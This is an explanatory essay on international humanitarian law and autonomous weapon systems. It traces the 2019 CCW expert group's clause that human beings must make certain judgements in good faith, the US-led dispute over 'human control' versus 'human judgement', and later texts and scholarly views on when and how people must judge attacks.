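# Human judgement in good faith and meaningful human control over weapons decisions

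## Attack decisions, the law that governs them and weapons that select targets

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how parties to a war may fight. Many of its rules require judgements about whether a building is a military target, how many civilians a strike will endanger, or whether that harm would be too great. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This puts time and distance between the judgement and the use of force. In 2019 states meeting in Geneva agreed that complying with IHL requires human beings to make certain judgements in good faith, on the information available to them at the time. The wider idea of meaningful human control also requires people to understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to direct and limit its effects.

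### An air strike from intelligence to weapon release

Suppose an air force wants to cut the supply of artillery shells to an enemy front. Political leaders and senior commanders have already set the campaign's aims and limits, including rules of engagement (orders on when, and against what, forces may open fire) and a list of sites that forces may not strike. Intelligence analysts study satellite images and intercepted calls and conclude that a warehouse at the edge of a town holds shells. They record what the building is, how the enemy uses it and what surrounds it. Specialists in weapons effects work out which bomb would destroy it, from what angle and at what hour, and estimate how many civilians the blast would endanger. A legal adviser comments on the plan, but a commander decides whether to approve the strike, ask for more intelligence or drop the idea.

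An aircrew then receives the coordinates, the time and the weapon. The crew, sometimes with a controller on the ground, checks that the scene at the target still matches the plan. They release the bomb if nothing has changed, but can hold fire if, for example, a bus has pulled up at the warehouse door. Once released, a satellite-guided bomb will fly to its coordinates whatever happens, while the crew may have a few seconds to steer a laser-guided one into an empty field. Analysts look at the damage afterwards and report whether the strike worked.

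Planning on this scale can take days or weeks. When the target is about to move, far fewer people may do the same work in minutes. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) presents the alliance's version of this sequence as an example of how armed forces can use weapons responsibly, partly because the process incorporates legal norms.

Each person in the chain makes only part of the decision. The analyst judges what the warehouse is, the commander judges whether it is worth the risk to the town, and the crew judges whether last night's picture is still accurate. By the time the weapon is released, though, they have together assigned a specific weapon to a specific building at a specific time.

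### What counts as an attack, and the three rules on making one

The main treaty rules on attacks are in the 1977 *Additional Protocol I*. Some major military powers, including the United States, are not parties to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote IHL. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) cites customary law alongside the treaty rules. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

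Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition applies to both sides, whoever started the war. An army that shells advancing tanks from its own trenches is carrying out attacks and is bound by the same rules as the invader. The term can have a broader meaning elsewhere in the law, as the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* explains, but the Article 49 meaning is the one that matters for a decision to strike.

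Distinction is the duty to aim only at military targets. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52 protects civilian objects and sets a two-part test for military ones. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change within hours. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only during that use. When in doubt about a house, a school or a place of worship, the attacker must presume that its use is civilian.

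Proportionality applies when a strike on a lawful target would also harm civilians. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit the strike if the expected harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A single army lorry parked against a full apartment block is a lawful target, but if the only available bomb would probably bring down the block, the deaths would be excessive for the sake of one lorry. If the target were instead the headquarters of an enemy offensive, the military advantage would be much greater, and a commander would have to weigh the case again and might still have to refrain. The comparison is based on what an attacker could expect before the strike. There is no formula for it, because lives and military advantage can't be measured in the same unit.

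Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to get the other two assessments right and to reduce harm even when a strike would be lawful. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. If army convoys cross a bridge at night and commuters cross it by day, planners who can strike at night should do so. Article 57 still applies after a strike is approved. Attackers, including the crew that sees the bus at the warehouse door, must cancel or suspend the strike once it is clear that the target is civilian or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

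### What an autonomous weapon changes

An officer who wants to clear enemy air-defence radars from a valley could instead replace the bomb with a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and circles while its sensors search. Before launch, the officer sets a target profile or accepts one from the manufacturer. The profile is a generalised description of the target in terms that sensors can measure, in this case the signal of a certain type of radar. The officer also sets an area (the valley floor) and a duration (two hours). After launch, software compares the sensor readings with the profile, and a match triggers the strike. The officer knows what kind of object the weapon should hit, but may not know which radar it will hit, or exactly when or where.

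This moves the human decision earlier. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that a person can commit to using force further in advance than with traditional weapons, based on assumptions about later circumstances. The same features appeal to militaries because such a weapon can operate where communications have failed and reacts faster than a system that waits for a person.

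The ICRC considers each engagement of a person or object by an autonomous weapon to be an attack that begins when a human activates the system. States and lawyers disagree about this. The argument for it is that humans must make the legal assessments, and activation is the last point at which they can be sure of making them. On this view, the officer in the valley has to consider every strike the munition might carry out anywhere on the valley floor during the two hours, taking into account changes the officer could reasonably foresee. The officer must judge whether any of those possible strikes would be unlawful, rather than assess one strike as with the single bomb on the warehouse.

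The difficulty of that question depends heavily on the target. In the ICRC's example, a profile built on an enemy submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel is unlikely to match a merchant ship. A profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily match the trucks of fleeing civilians. People are even harder to distinguish, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender, whom the law protects, may produce sensor readings similar to those of a soldier about to raise one to fire. For this reason, the ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and limits the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships.

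*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) presents the opposing case that distinction limits how, when and where commanders may use autonomous weapons, but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The two positions disagree over weapons that target people, but are closer on weapons that target machines. The ICRC would allow a weapon that hunts submarines in empty water, and its critics accept that autonomous weapons cannot lawfully be used in some settings.

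Autonomous weapons don't require advanced technology. Mines meet the ICRC's definition, as do some of the guns that navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. So far armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against plainly military objects, in places without civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, expects machine learning to widen the range of targets and environments.

Much of the debate depends on which weapons count as autonomous in this sense. A missile that homes in on a tank the pilot has chosen does not, because the pilot selected the tank and the missile only steers. The draft definition in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a negotiating text from the Geneva talks, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A note to the draft adds that a weapon stays within the definition even if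 an operator sets the parameters of the target, so choosing a target profile does not count as choosing the target.

### Software that advises, and people in, on and out of the loop

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or assessments to a person, who then decides. It might scan drone footage for vehicles that look like rocket launchers, or rank a list of buildings by their likely military use. One example is the American Maven Smart System, which, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, helps frontline operators identify and strike targets, with approval going through the chain of command.

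In the warehouse strike, such software would do part of the analysts' work before the commander decides. An autonomous weapon selects its target after the last human decision that the attack requires. One operation can use both, as when software suggests the valley and a loitering munition then searches it. The worry with decision support is that the person who approves each strike may do so without any real thought. An autonomous weapon may fire when the situation no longer matches what the person expected, even if that person thought hard about the attack.

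Writers often sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A human is *in* the loop if the system cannot engage a target until that person approves. Examples are a remotely piloted drone whose operator picks the target and fires, and a strike that a commander approves on software's advice. A human is *on* the loop if the system can select and engage targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Many shipboard missile defences work this way, and the ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all current autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. A human is *out of* the loop if nobody can intervene after activation, as with a mine in the ground or a loitering munition beyond radio contact.

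These labels are useful shorthand, but they can mislead. An operator in the loop may have only ten seconds and a blurred image, while a commander out of the loop may have spent a week making sure that only warships will enter the area. A supervisor on the loop can contribute little if the weapon fires faster than a person can react. The labels also leave out the work before activation, when most of the legal judgement in an ordinary strike takes place.

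### The Geneva talks

States have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. It has 128 parties, and its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on what the UN calls "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the group is a forum of states, and their delegations negotiate its conclusions line by line.

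The CCW works by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate largely on states that used this rule against meaningful progress (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The rule also gives weight to the texts that do pass, because states with opposed interests have all accepted them, but the need for their agreement encourages vague wording. Even in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the parties agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument without settling whether it would bind them.

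The states agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) record in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* that the states disagree about how it applies and whether existing law is sufficient. Boulanin and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to two readings of the law. On one reading, IHL regulates effects, so a military may combine people and machines however it likes as long as the results are lawful. On the other, IHL also requires people to make evaluations and judgements themselves.

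The second reading leaves open whether an honest human judgement is enough, or whether the person must also be able to control what the weapon does after launch. Suppose the officer in the valley has studied the intelligence carefully and honestly concludes that every radar matching the profile is military and well away from civilians. An hour after launch, while the munition is still circling, families fleeing a village that had seemed safe stop to rest beside one of the radars. The officer's judgement was honest, and it was sound on the information available at the time, but the munition could still strike that radar.

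## How the requirement of judgement in good faith is worded

Under the good-faith clause, complying with international humanitarian law when using autonomous weapons "requires inter alia that human beings make certain judgements in good faith". People must base these judgements on how they assess whatever information is available when they decide. The clause covers judgements made by people and mentions none made by the weapon. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed on it in August 2019, in paragraph 17(f) of its report for that year (UN document CCW/GGE.1/2019/3). *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), by Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, reproduces the clause in an annex.

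The word "requires" presents the duty as part of existing law, rather than as advice or a new rule. "Inter alia", Latin for "among other things", leaves the list of requirements open, so an honest judgement is necessary but may not be sufficient. A state that wants people to be able to stop a weapon after launch can argue that IHL also requires this, and a state that disagrees can reply that the clause does not mention it.

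"Human beings" could mean anyone from an analyst to a general. "Certain judgements" is just as vague. The clause mentions distinction, proportionality and precautions, so it presumably means the judgements those rules call for, but "certain" suggests that machines may do some of this work. The clause does not define good faith either.

Paragraph 17 also states that IHL places obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, not on machines (point b). The operators and commanders who use the weapons must apply the rules through a chain of responsible command and control (point d). Human judgement is "essential" to ensuring that the weapons' use complies with international law (point e). The word "control" appears in these conclusions only in the military term "command and control", which refers to authority over forces. None of the conclusions requires anyone to be able to redirect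 or stop a weapon.

### The dispute over "control"

That absence was deliberate. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE, the United States argued that "human control" was the wrong thing to discuss. It preferred the wording of Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

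The paper distinguishes judgement from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike a system recommends has full control of the weapon but exercises little or no judgement. Automation can improve judgement by taking over basic tasks, which gives people more time to understand the wider situation. Sometimes a machine serves people's intentions better by taking control away from them. For example, a US Air Force system takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed.

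The United States also objected on legal and practical grounds. The purpose of earlier weapons treaties, including the CCW and its protocols, is to make the use of weapons consistent with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and human control is only a means to that end. Control systems also vary so much between weapons that a standard written for one may be of little use for another. The word "appropriate" was meant to be flexible, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles may work better with less human involvement than other weapons need.

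The button example shows that control is worth little without judgement. It doesn't show that judgement alone is enough, and the United States did not quite claim this. Its paper describes the main issue as making sure that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The directive accordingly aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which include unacceptable civilian harm beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. Even a strike on an authorised target could count as unintended if the facts change after authorisation, for example because the parties have agreed a ceasefire. As the United States quoted it in 2018, the directive also required weapons to complete their engagements within the time that commanders and operators intended or, if they could not, to stop or request further human input.

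In the valley, a strike on the radar beside the resting families might well count as an unintended engagement. The time limit would not prevent it, because the munition would still be within its two hours. The munition would not have malfunctioned either, since it would have found the kind of radar it was designed to find. The American approach therefore requires more than honesty from the officer, but it relies on testing, training and design to make the result match the officer's intention, and does not require that the officer be able to intervene.

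The *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) records that many other delegations considered meaningful human control necessary for complying with IHL. Some called for direct control, and several thought control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others replied that every weapon has a point after which nobody can intervene, and some noted that many existing weapons cannot be supervised in real time. Delegations did not agree on a single account of human control. However, *Convergence* (2019), a review by the Dutch peace organisation PAX of European statements at the GGE's March session, found more agreement on the human role than observers might have expected.

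A year earlier, the GGE had come closer to control by addressing what a person can do to a weapon already in operation, which the good-faith clause does not cover. Its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) states that humans must retain responsibility for the use of force, and that this "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon" if that is necessary for complying with IHL. The extension applies only "to the extent possible or feasible", and "could" makes it an option rather than a duty.

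### How the clause entered the 2019 report

The closest earlier wording is in another American working paper, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (28 March 2019). According to the paper, information in war is often poor because of stress, chaos and enemy deception, so commanders and other decision-makers must make a "good faith assessment" of the information "available to them at the time". A footnote cites the defence department's *Law of War Manual*, so the idea was already part of American military doctrine before it was applied to autonomous weapons.

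The sentence appears in a discussion of when people may rely on machines for advice. The example is a radar that traces incoming shells back to the gun that fired them, so that a commander can decide whether to fire back. The paper separately discusses weapons that select targets the commander did not know about when activating them, such as a system that shoots down incoming rockets. For these weapons, the United States asks whether the commander intends to hit only military objectives, whether the system is reliable enough to do so, and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

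By August, "commanders and other decision-makers" had become "human beings". Good faith now applied to the judgement as well as to the reading of the evidence behind it, and the requirement covered all use of the weapons under discussion. The American sentence mainly concerns how people should decide when their information is incomplete, while the GGE's clause also requires that people, and not only machines, make some of the decisions. The similar wording makes an American origin likely but does not prove that the United States proposed the final sentence.

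The Chair, Ljupco Jivan Gjorgjinski, circulated draft conclusions over the summer. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, lists versions dated 19 May, 19 June and 9, 19 and 21 August in its *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The final negotiations ran until 03:08 on 22 August. Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will described them the same day in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (2019). According to Acheson, the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to every reference to human control but accepted "consideration of the human element" instead. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried and failed to restore "human control" to the text. In the last hours, the US delegation said that it was open to discussing the concept in future.

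Acheson, who campaigns for a ban, attributes the four states' position to their interest in developing such weapons. That explanation is debatable, but Acheson's account of the negotiations fits the Chair's more diplomatic one. According to the Chair's summary, some delegations doubted whether "human control" was a useful focus, because people interpreted the term differently and full human control would not solve every problem. Under the consensus rule, their objection was enough to keep the term out.

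Both camps could probably accept the word "judgement", but for different reasons. The United States already used it in its policy. States that favoured control could hardly deny that a person needs to exercise judgement, and they could still argue that judgement without control was not enough. The ICRC welcomed the report's conclusions but said that its main concern about these weapons was still the loss of human control over the use of force.

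### Why the clause is not a Guiding Principle

The good-faith clause is not among the eleven Guiding Principles, the best-known product of these talks. The GGE had drawn up ten "possible" principles in 2018, including keeping humans responsible for decisions on using weapons, reviewing the legality of new weapons and not describing the technology in human terms. None mentions good faith or requires a person to make a judgement.

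The Chair tried different ways of connecting the 2019 conclusions to this list. In May the draft conclusions were sub-points under the existing principles. In June the Chair suggested that some of them might become new principles. In the end the GGE added only one, principle (c), which says that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of the weapons complies with international law. This interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. According to Acheson, the new principle was one of the places where the four states refused to accept "human control".

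The most likely reason for leaving the clause out is therefore practical. States had largely settled the list in 2018, and any addition about the human role reopened the argument over control. The GGE could put narrower points on which it already agreed in the report's conclusions.

In November 2019 the treaty's parties endorsed the Guiding Principles and attached them to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). France and Germany also presented the principles as a political declaration, according to Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. Because the good-faith clause was placed outside the principles, it was neither endorsed and attached with them nor presented as part of the declaration. The November meeting did ask the GGE to consider its earlier conclusions in later work, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 8* notes, so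 later drafters could still use the clause.

In substance, the clause demands more than the famous list of principles. A state could satisfy the principle on human responsibility by naming an officer who will answer for whatever a weapon does, even if that officer never considered the attack. The clause requires someone to have considered it. Moyes (2019), writing for Article 36, complained that the first principle, that IHL continues to apply, adds nothing because everyone already took this for granted. That complaint is harder to make about the good-faith clause, because the words "human beings" rule out a possible reading of the law that would let a military leave every judgement to software.

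### The legal weight of a consensus report

The GGE's report is evidence of how states understand the law, but it is not a treaty, and the clause doesn't bind anyone by itself. If people must make these judgements, that duty comes from *Additional Protocol I* and customary law, which the clause is written as a description of.

Paragraph 17 is fairly good evidence of how states interpret IHL, because the GGE adopts its reports by consensus. The Chair's summary lists it among the paragraphs on which states agreed "on ideas and concepts as worded", separately from those that still needed work. If a state such as the United States or Russia later claimed that IHL allows software to make all the judgements in an attack, it would have to explain why it had agreed to the opposite.

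This argument has limits. Under the general law on treaties, interpreters take account of later agreements among a treaty's parties about what it means. But the CCW and *Additional Protocol I* have different parties, and the United States belongs only to the CCW. It is also unclear whether delegations working on an experts' report intended to settle the meaning of a different treaty. A court or a military lawyer could cite the clause as persuasive, but would still have to find the duty in the underlying rules. States also agreed only that people must make "certain judgements", and this vague wording doesn't show that they agreed on which ones.

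### Later wordings

The six states that later wrote the draft articles proposed *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), which repeats the clause almost word for word. The document would not be binding, since parties would only "intend to" put the principles into practice "as appropriate", without prejudice to later talks.

The proposal also uses the disputed word "control", but in a narrower sense. Under the proposal, States should develop weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control, as far as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances. This standard applies to the effects of an attack and does not require a person to supervise the weapon. An officer could meet the standard in advance by choosing a small area, a short duration and a narrow target profile, if those limits were enough to keep the effects lawful.

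The same states changed the clause much more in their draft articles of 2023. Under Article 2, a combatant's reliance on autonomous functions "to identify, select, or engage targets" must be in good faith, in light of the information available at the time, and "consistent with due diligence" (broadly, taking proper care) in applying the three rules on attacks.

The 2019 clause starts with the judgements that people must make, whereas Article 2 starts with a person who lets a machine perform part of the task and concerns whether that person's trust in the machine is justified. Article 2 also covers fewer people, because it refers to "a combatant", which normally means a member of the armed forces, while "human beings" in the 2019 clause could include a civilian analyst or an engineer. However, other articles in the same text as Article 2 give duties to commanders, planners and operators.

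Due diligence makes the standard stricter, because an officer who sincerely trusts a badly tested weapon may still have failed to take care. Article 2 lists three things that may affect whether relying on the machine is lawful: how well the autonomous function should perform, what alternatives customary military practice offers, and how urgent the situation is. Performance and urgency come from the American working paper of 2019, which gives the example of software that classifies possible targets. Relying on the software during combat would seem reasonable if it rarely mistakes civilian objects for military ones and other intelligence supports its classification. Striking at once would not seem reasonable if the software often makes that mistake, the context contradicts its classification and there is time to find out more.

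Article 3 requires the weapon to be reliable enough, in the circumstances, for force to be directed at military objectives. Article 5 lists monitoring the weapon's operation as a precaution that may be feasible. The officer in the valley would therefore have to consider monitoring the munition and could not assume that the decision ended at launch. If a radio link were not feasible, however, the draft articles would not necessarily forbid the attack. The six states' draft, which remained a proposal, also includes an article explaining that it clarifies existing law and creates no new obligation.

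The GGE's 2023 report moved away from the person's judgement. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) identifies the report's main conclusion as a rule that states must not use these weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". Article 36 calls this circular, and it is, because it means only that a weapon nobody can use lawfully is unlawful to use. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) records that the report also requires states to comply with international law throughout a weapon's life. Neither rule specifies what an officer must decide before launching a weapon that can be used lawfully.

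The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, applies more widely, to military AI in general, including decision-support systems. States that endorse it make a commitment, which is not legally binding, to train the people who use or approve such systems so that they can understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgements suited to the context and resist automation bias. The declaration therefore addresses whether a person is equipped to judge, which the good-faith clause does not.

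Of these texts, only Directive 3000.09 is an order, and it applies only within the US defence department. The department issued it in 2012 and kept the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement when it reissued the directive in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgement. Whether they do so in a particular attack depends on their training, their orders and the law of war. The United States acknowledged in 2018 that the policy deliberately permits weapons whose software directs them to make "decisions" related to targeting.

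| Text | Who must judge | About what | By what standard | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE report, 2019 | Human beings | "Certain judgements" needed to comply with IHL | Good faith, on the information available at the time | No, but it claims to describe binding law |
| Joint principles of the six states, 2022 | Human beings | The same judgements | The same standard | No; a proposal for voluntary practice |
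| Draft articles of the six states, 2023 (Article 2) | A combatant | Relying on a machine to identify, select or engage targets | Good faith, on the information available at the time, plus due diligence | No; a proposal that disclaims any new obligation |
| GGE report, 2023 (main conclusion) | Nobody specified | Whether a weapon can be used lawfully | Compliance with IHL | No, but it restates binding law |
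| Political Declaration, 2023 | People who use or approve military AI | Use of the system | Judgement suited to the context, supported by training | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | The use of force | "Appropriate levels" of judgement, which the weapon's design must allow | Only within the US defence department |

Of the texts in the table, only those of 2019 and 2022 and the draft articles mention good faith, and only the draft articles add an explicit duty of care. The draft articles come from a group that includes the United States, the main opponent of "human control". This suggests that the states that preferred "judgement" also thought honesty was not enough. They disagreed with supporters of "human control" mainly over whether to add a requirement of care before the attack or of control over the weapon during it.

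The group later split on that point. At the GGE in 2025, the United States still maintained that IHL does not require human control as such. The United Kingdom accepted this but replied that control is essential for complying with IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It held that people must be able to make informed judgements about using the weapons and control their effects. According to Acheson, the United Kingdom had helped keep "human control" out of the 2019 report.

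### Two looser commitments of 2026

In February 2026 the US defence department insisted that Anthropic, an AI company, let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department then made an agreement with a competitor, OpenAI, which published some of the terms. These bar the department from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. How much this excludes is uncertain, because the United States denies that IHL requires human control as such, and Directive 3000.09 uses the term "judgement" instead. The published term sets no standard for the person's decision and binds only the department and OpenAI.

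The second commitment has no agreed wording. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Canada, one of the six states behind the joint proposals, has used "involvement" to cover both human judgement and human control, but the word could also cover an operator who presses the button without thinking. There is no text to show whether the two presidents meant to rule that out.

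## Which judgements people must make, and when

The 2019 clause requires human beings to make "certain judgements" but does not list them. The list has to come from the rules on attacks, each of which requires somebody to answer certain questions. Sensors can help answer most of these questions, but measurement alone cannot fully settle any of them.

| Rule | Judgement | What a sensor might measure | What that leaves open |
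|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is this object a military objective? | Shape, heat, radar signal, position | Whether it contributes to military action, and whether destroying it now offers a definite advantage |
| Distinction | Is this person a civilian and, if so, taking a direct part in hostilities? | Clothing, weapons, movement | The purpose of the person's conduct and its link to the fighting |
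| Distinction | Is this soldier surrendering, or too badly hurt to fight? | Raised arms, a white flag, lack of movement | What the gesture means in that situation |
| Proportionality | What civilian harm should the attacker expect? | People nearby, blast radius, strength of buildings | Which indirect effects are foreseeable |
| Proportionality | What military advantage should the attacker anticipate? | Likely damage to the target | How much that damage matters to the operation |
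| Proportionality | Would the harm be excessive? | Nothing directly | The whole comparison |
| Precautions | Which precautions are feasible? | Weapons within range, time remaining | How much risk and delay the attacker should accept |
| Precautions | Should the attack stop? | Changes at the scene | Whether a change alters any earlier answer |

Nobody has to answer all these questions alone. When states negotiated *Additional Protocol I*, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically carry out the duties in Article 57. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), most states now take a broader view. The British military manual, for example, extends the duties to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, including a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative.

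Boulanin and colleagues found the same disagreement over autonomous weapons. Some states and experts want a single commander to be responsible for the decision to use one, while others would share the responsibility across the chain of command. Sharing fits the way armed forces already work, but each person may assume that somebody else has made the difficult judgement. In a background paper, Article 36 (2016) accepts that many people and machines may supply the information, but says that knowledge of the aim, the weapon and the surroundings must at some point come together so that someone can make an informed judgement.

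### Facts and evaluations

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. This suggests that machines could establish facts, which people would then evaluate.

Some cases fit the division well. A camera can detect a white flag, but states disagree about what one means. Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base, and film of the theft could look the same whatever the motive. If the motive is to help the enemy, the theft is direct participation in hostilities and the civilian loses protection from attack while it lasts, but a civilian who steals for personal gain stays protected.

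Suppose software reports a 90% probability that a vehicle is a rocket launcher. Even if the figure is accurate, whether 90% is enough to justify an attack is a legal question, and military manuals differ on it. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom treats a doubtful target as protected only when the doubt is substantial. Sari argues against any fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage at stake and the risk a mistake would create. An engineer who sets a weapon to fire at 90% has therefore decided part of the legal question, perhaps years before the attack.

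Estimating civilian harm also takes both calculation and judgement. Software can predict how many people a blast would injure, but the ICRC also counts indirect harm that an attacker could reasonably foresee, such as illness after a strike cuts off a town's water. Someone has to decide how remote an effect can be and still count.

Sari tests the division by breaking the duty to verify a target into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target meets the legal definition, and confirm that these findings apply to the particular object about to be hit. Sari applies them to the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals, much like the munition in the valley. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and load their signals into the munition's library. After launch,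 the munition gathers more information, checks a signal against the library and confirms the target. Because the signal defines this class of target, a match leaves little to judge about what the object is.

Sari's second case is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In normal use a pilot assigns it a target, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and chooses a target. This version would rely on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally important ones. A long barrel on a tracked chassis usually belongs to a working gun, but it could belong to a wreck whose destruction would offer no military advantage.

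The division between facts and evaluations is therefore more useful for finding where people have judged than for deciding what machines may do. With the Harpy, people make most of the evaluations when they compile the library, set the required level of certainty and choose the area. A weapon that changed its own target profile or threshold after launch would replace a judgement that people had already made. Boulanin and colleagues describe an intermediate legal position that suits the Harpy fairly well. On this view, people alone are responsible for applying the law, but they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines when doing so is more likely to reduce unlawful harm.

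### Judging a class of targets or a single attack

An officer who activates a weapon before anyone knows its exact targets can judge them only as a class. States and lawyers disagree about whether the law allows this and, if so, how large the class may be.

The United States defended such judgements in its 2019 paper on implementing IHL. It pointed out that the rules apply to "attacks". A single shot may be only part of an attack, and activating a weapon may not be an attack at all.

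In the paper's simplest case, an operator identifies an enemy missile launcher and fires a missile that homes in on the launcher's signals. The legal analysis is almost the same as for an unguided weapon, because the operator has chosen the target. In a harder case, a commander expects enemy tanks to come through a mountain pass and lays anti-tank mines there, without knowing which tank will set one off. The United States applies the same tests of intention, reliability and civilian harm to the mines as to a system that shoots down rockets. If the pass is itself a military objective, the commander may direct the mines against the area rather than the tanks, to keep the enemy out.

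The United States added that a weapon able to seek out enemy forces entering an area might distinguish combatants from civilians better than a minefield or artillery fire. The duty to take precautions could then favour the autonomous weapon. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also discusses the case of targets unknown at activation.

This position fits long-standing practice. A ship's crew cannot examine each incoming missile before switching on the guns that shoot missiles down, and a rule requiring this would make the defence useless. But the reasoning has no obvious limit. If one judgement can cover every tank in a mountain pass for a night, it is hard to say why another could not cover every tank in a province for a month.

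Article 36 wants to prevent that kind of expansion. It reads several provisions of *Additional Protocol I* together. An attacker must aim at a specific military objective, the objective must offer an advantage in the circumstances at the time, and the people who plan or decide upon the attack must make that assessment. Article 36 therefore argues that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. A single attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it needs limits. Otherwise one approval could cover a large operation that seemed lawful overall but included strikes that were unlawful in themselves. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) proposes that people have a legal duty to control when, where and for how long they use these weapons, so that they can apply the wider rules.

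The ICRC reaches similar limits through different reasoning. It treats each attack as starting when the weapon is activated, so it does not require a new decision before every strike, but it requires the user to have assessed every possible strike in advance. It considers this realistic only if the user restricts the targets, area, duration and number of strikes, and keeps the weapon away from civilians. Older treaties contain comparable limits. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban if they meet conditions that include having fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object.

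The ICRC also restricts how users may combine strikes when they assess proportionality. If several radars form one air-defence system, the user may assess the advantage of hitting each radar in light of the attack on the whole system. If the strikes have no such connection, the user must weigh the harm and advantage of each one separately.

Sari doubts that a person can finish the legal work at activation, however small the area. The duty to verify concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit, and nobody knows at launch which object that will be. Sari cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The appeals judges looked at specific incidents and refused to decide whether attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place. Sari concludes that either no one can lawfully use an autonomous weapon, which neither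 the ICRC nor most states believe, or the machine must carry out part of the legal assessment after launch. Sari favours the second view.

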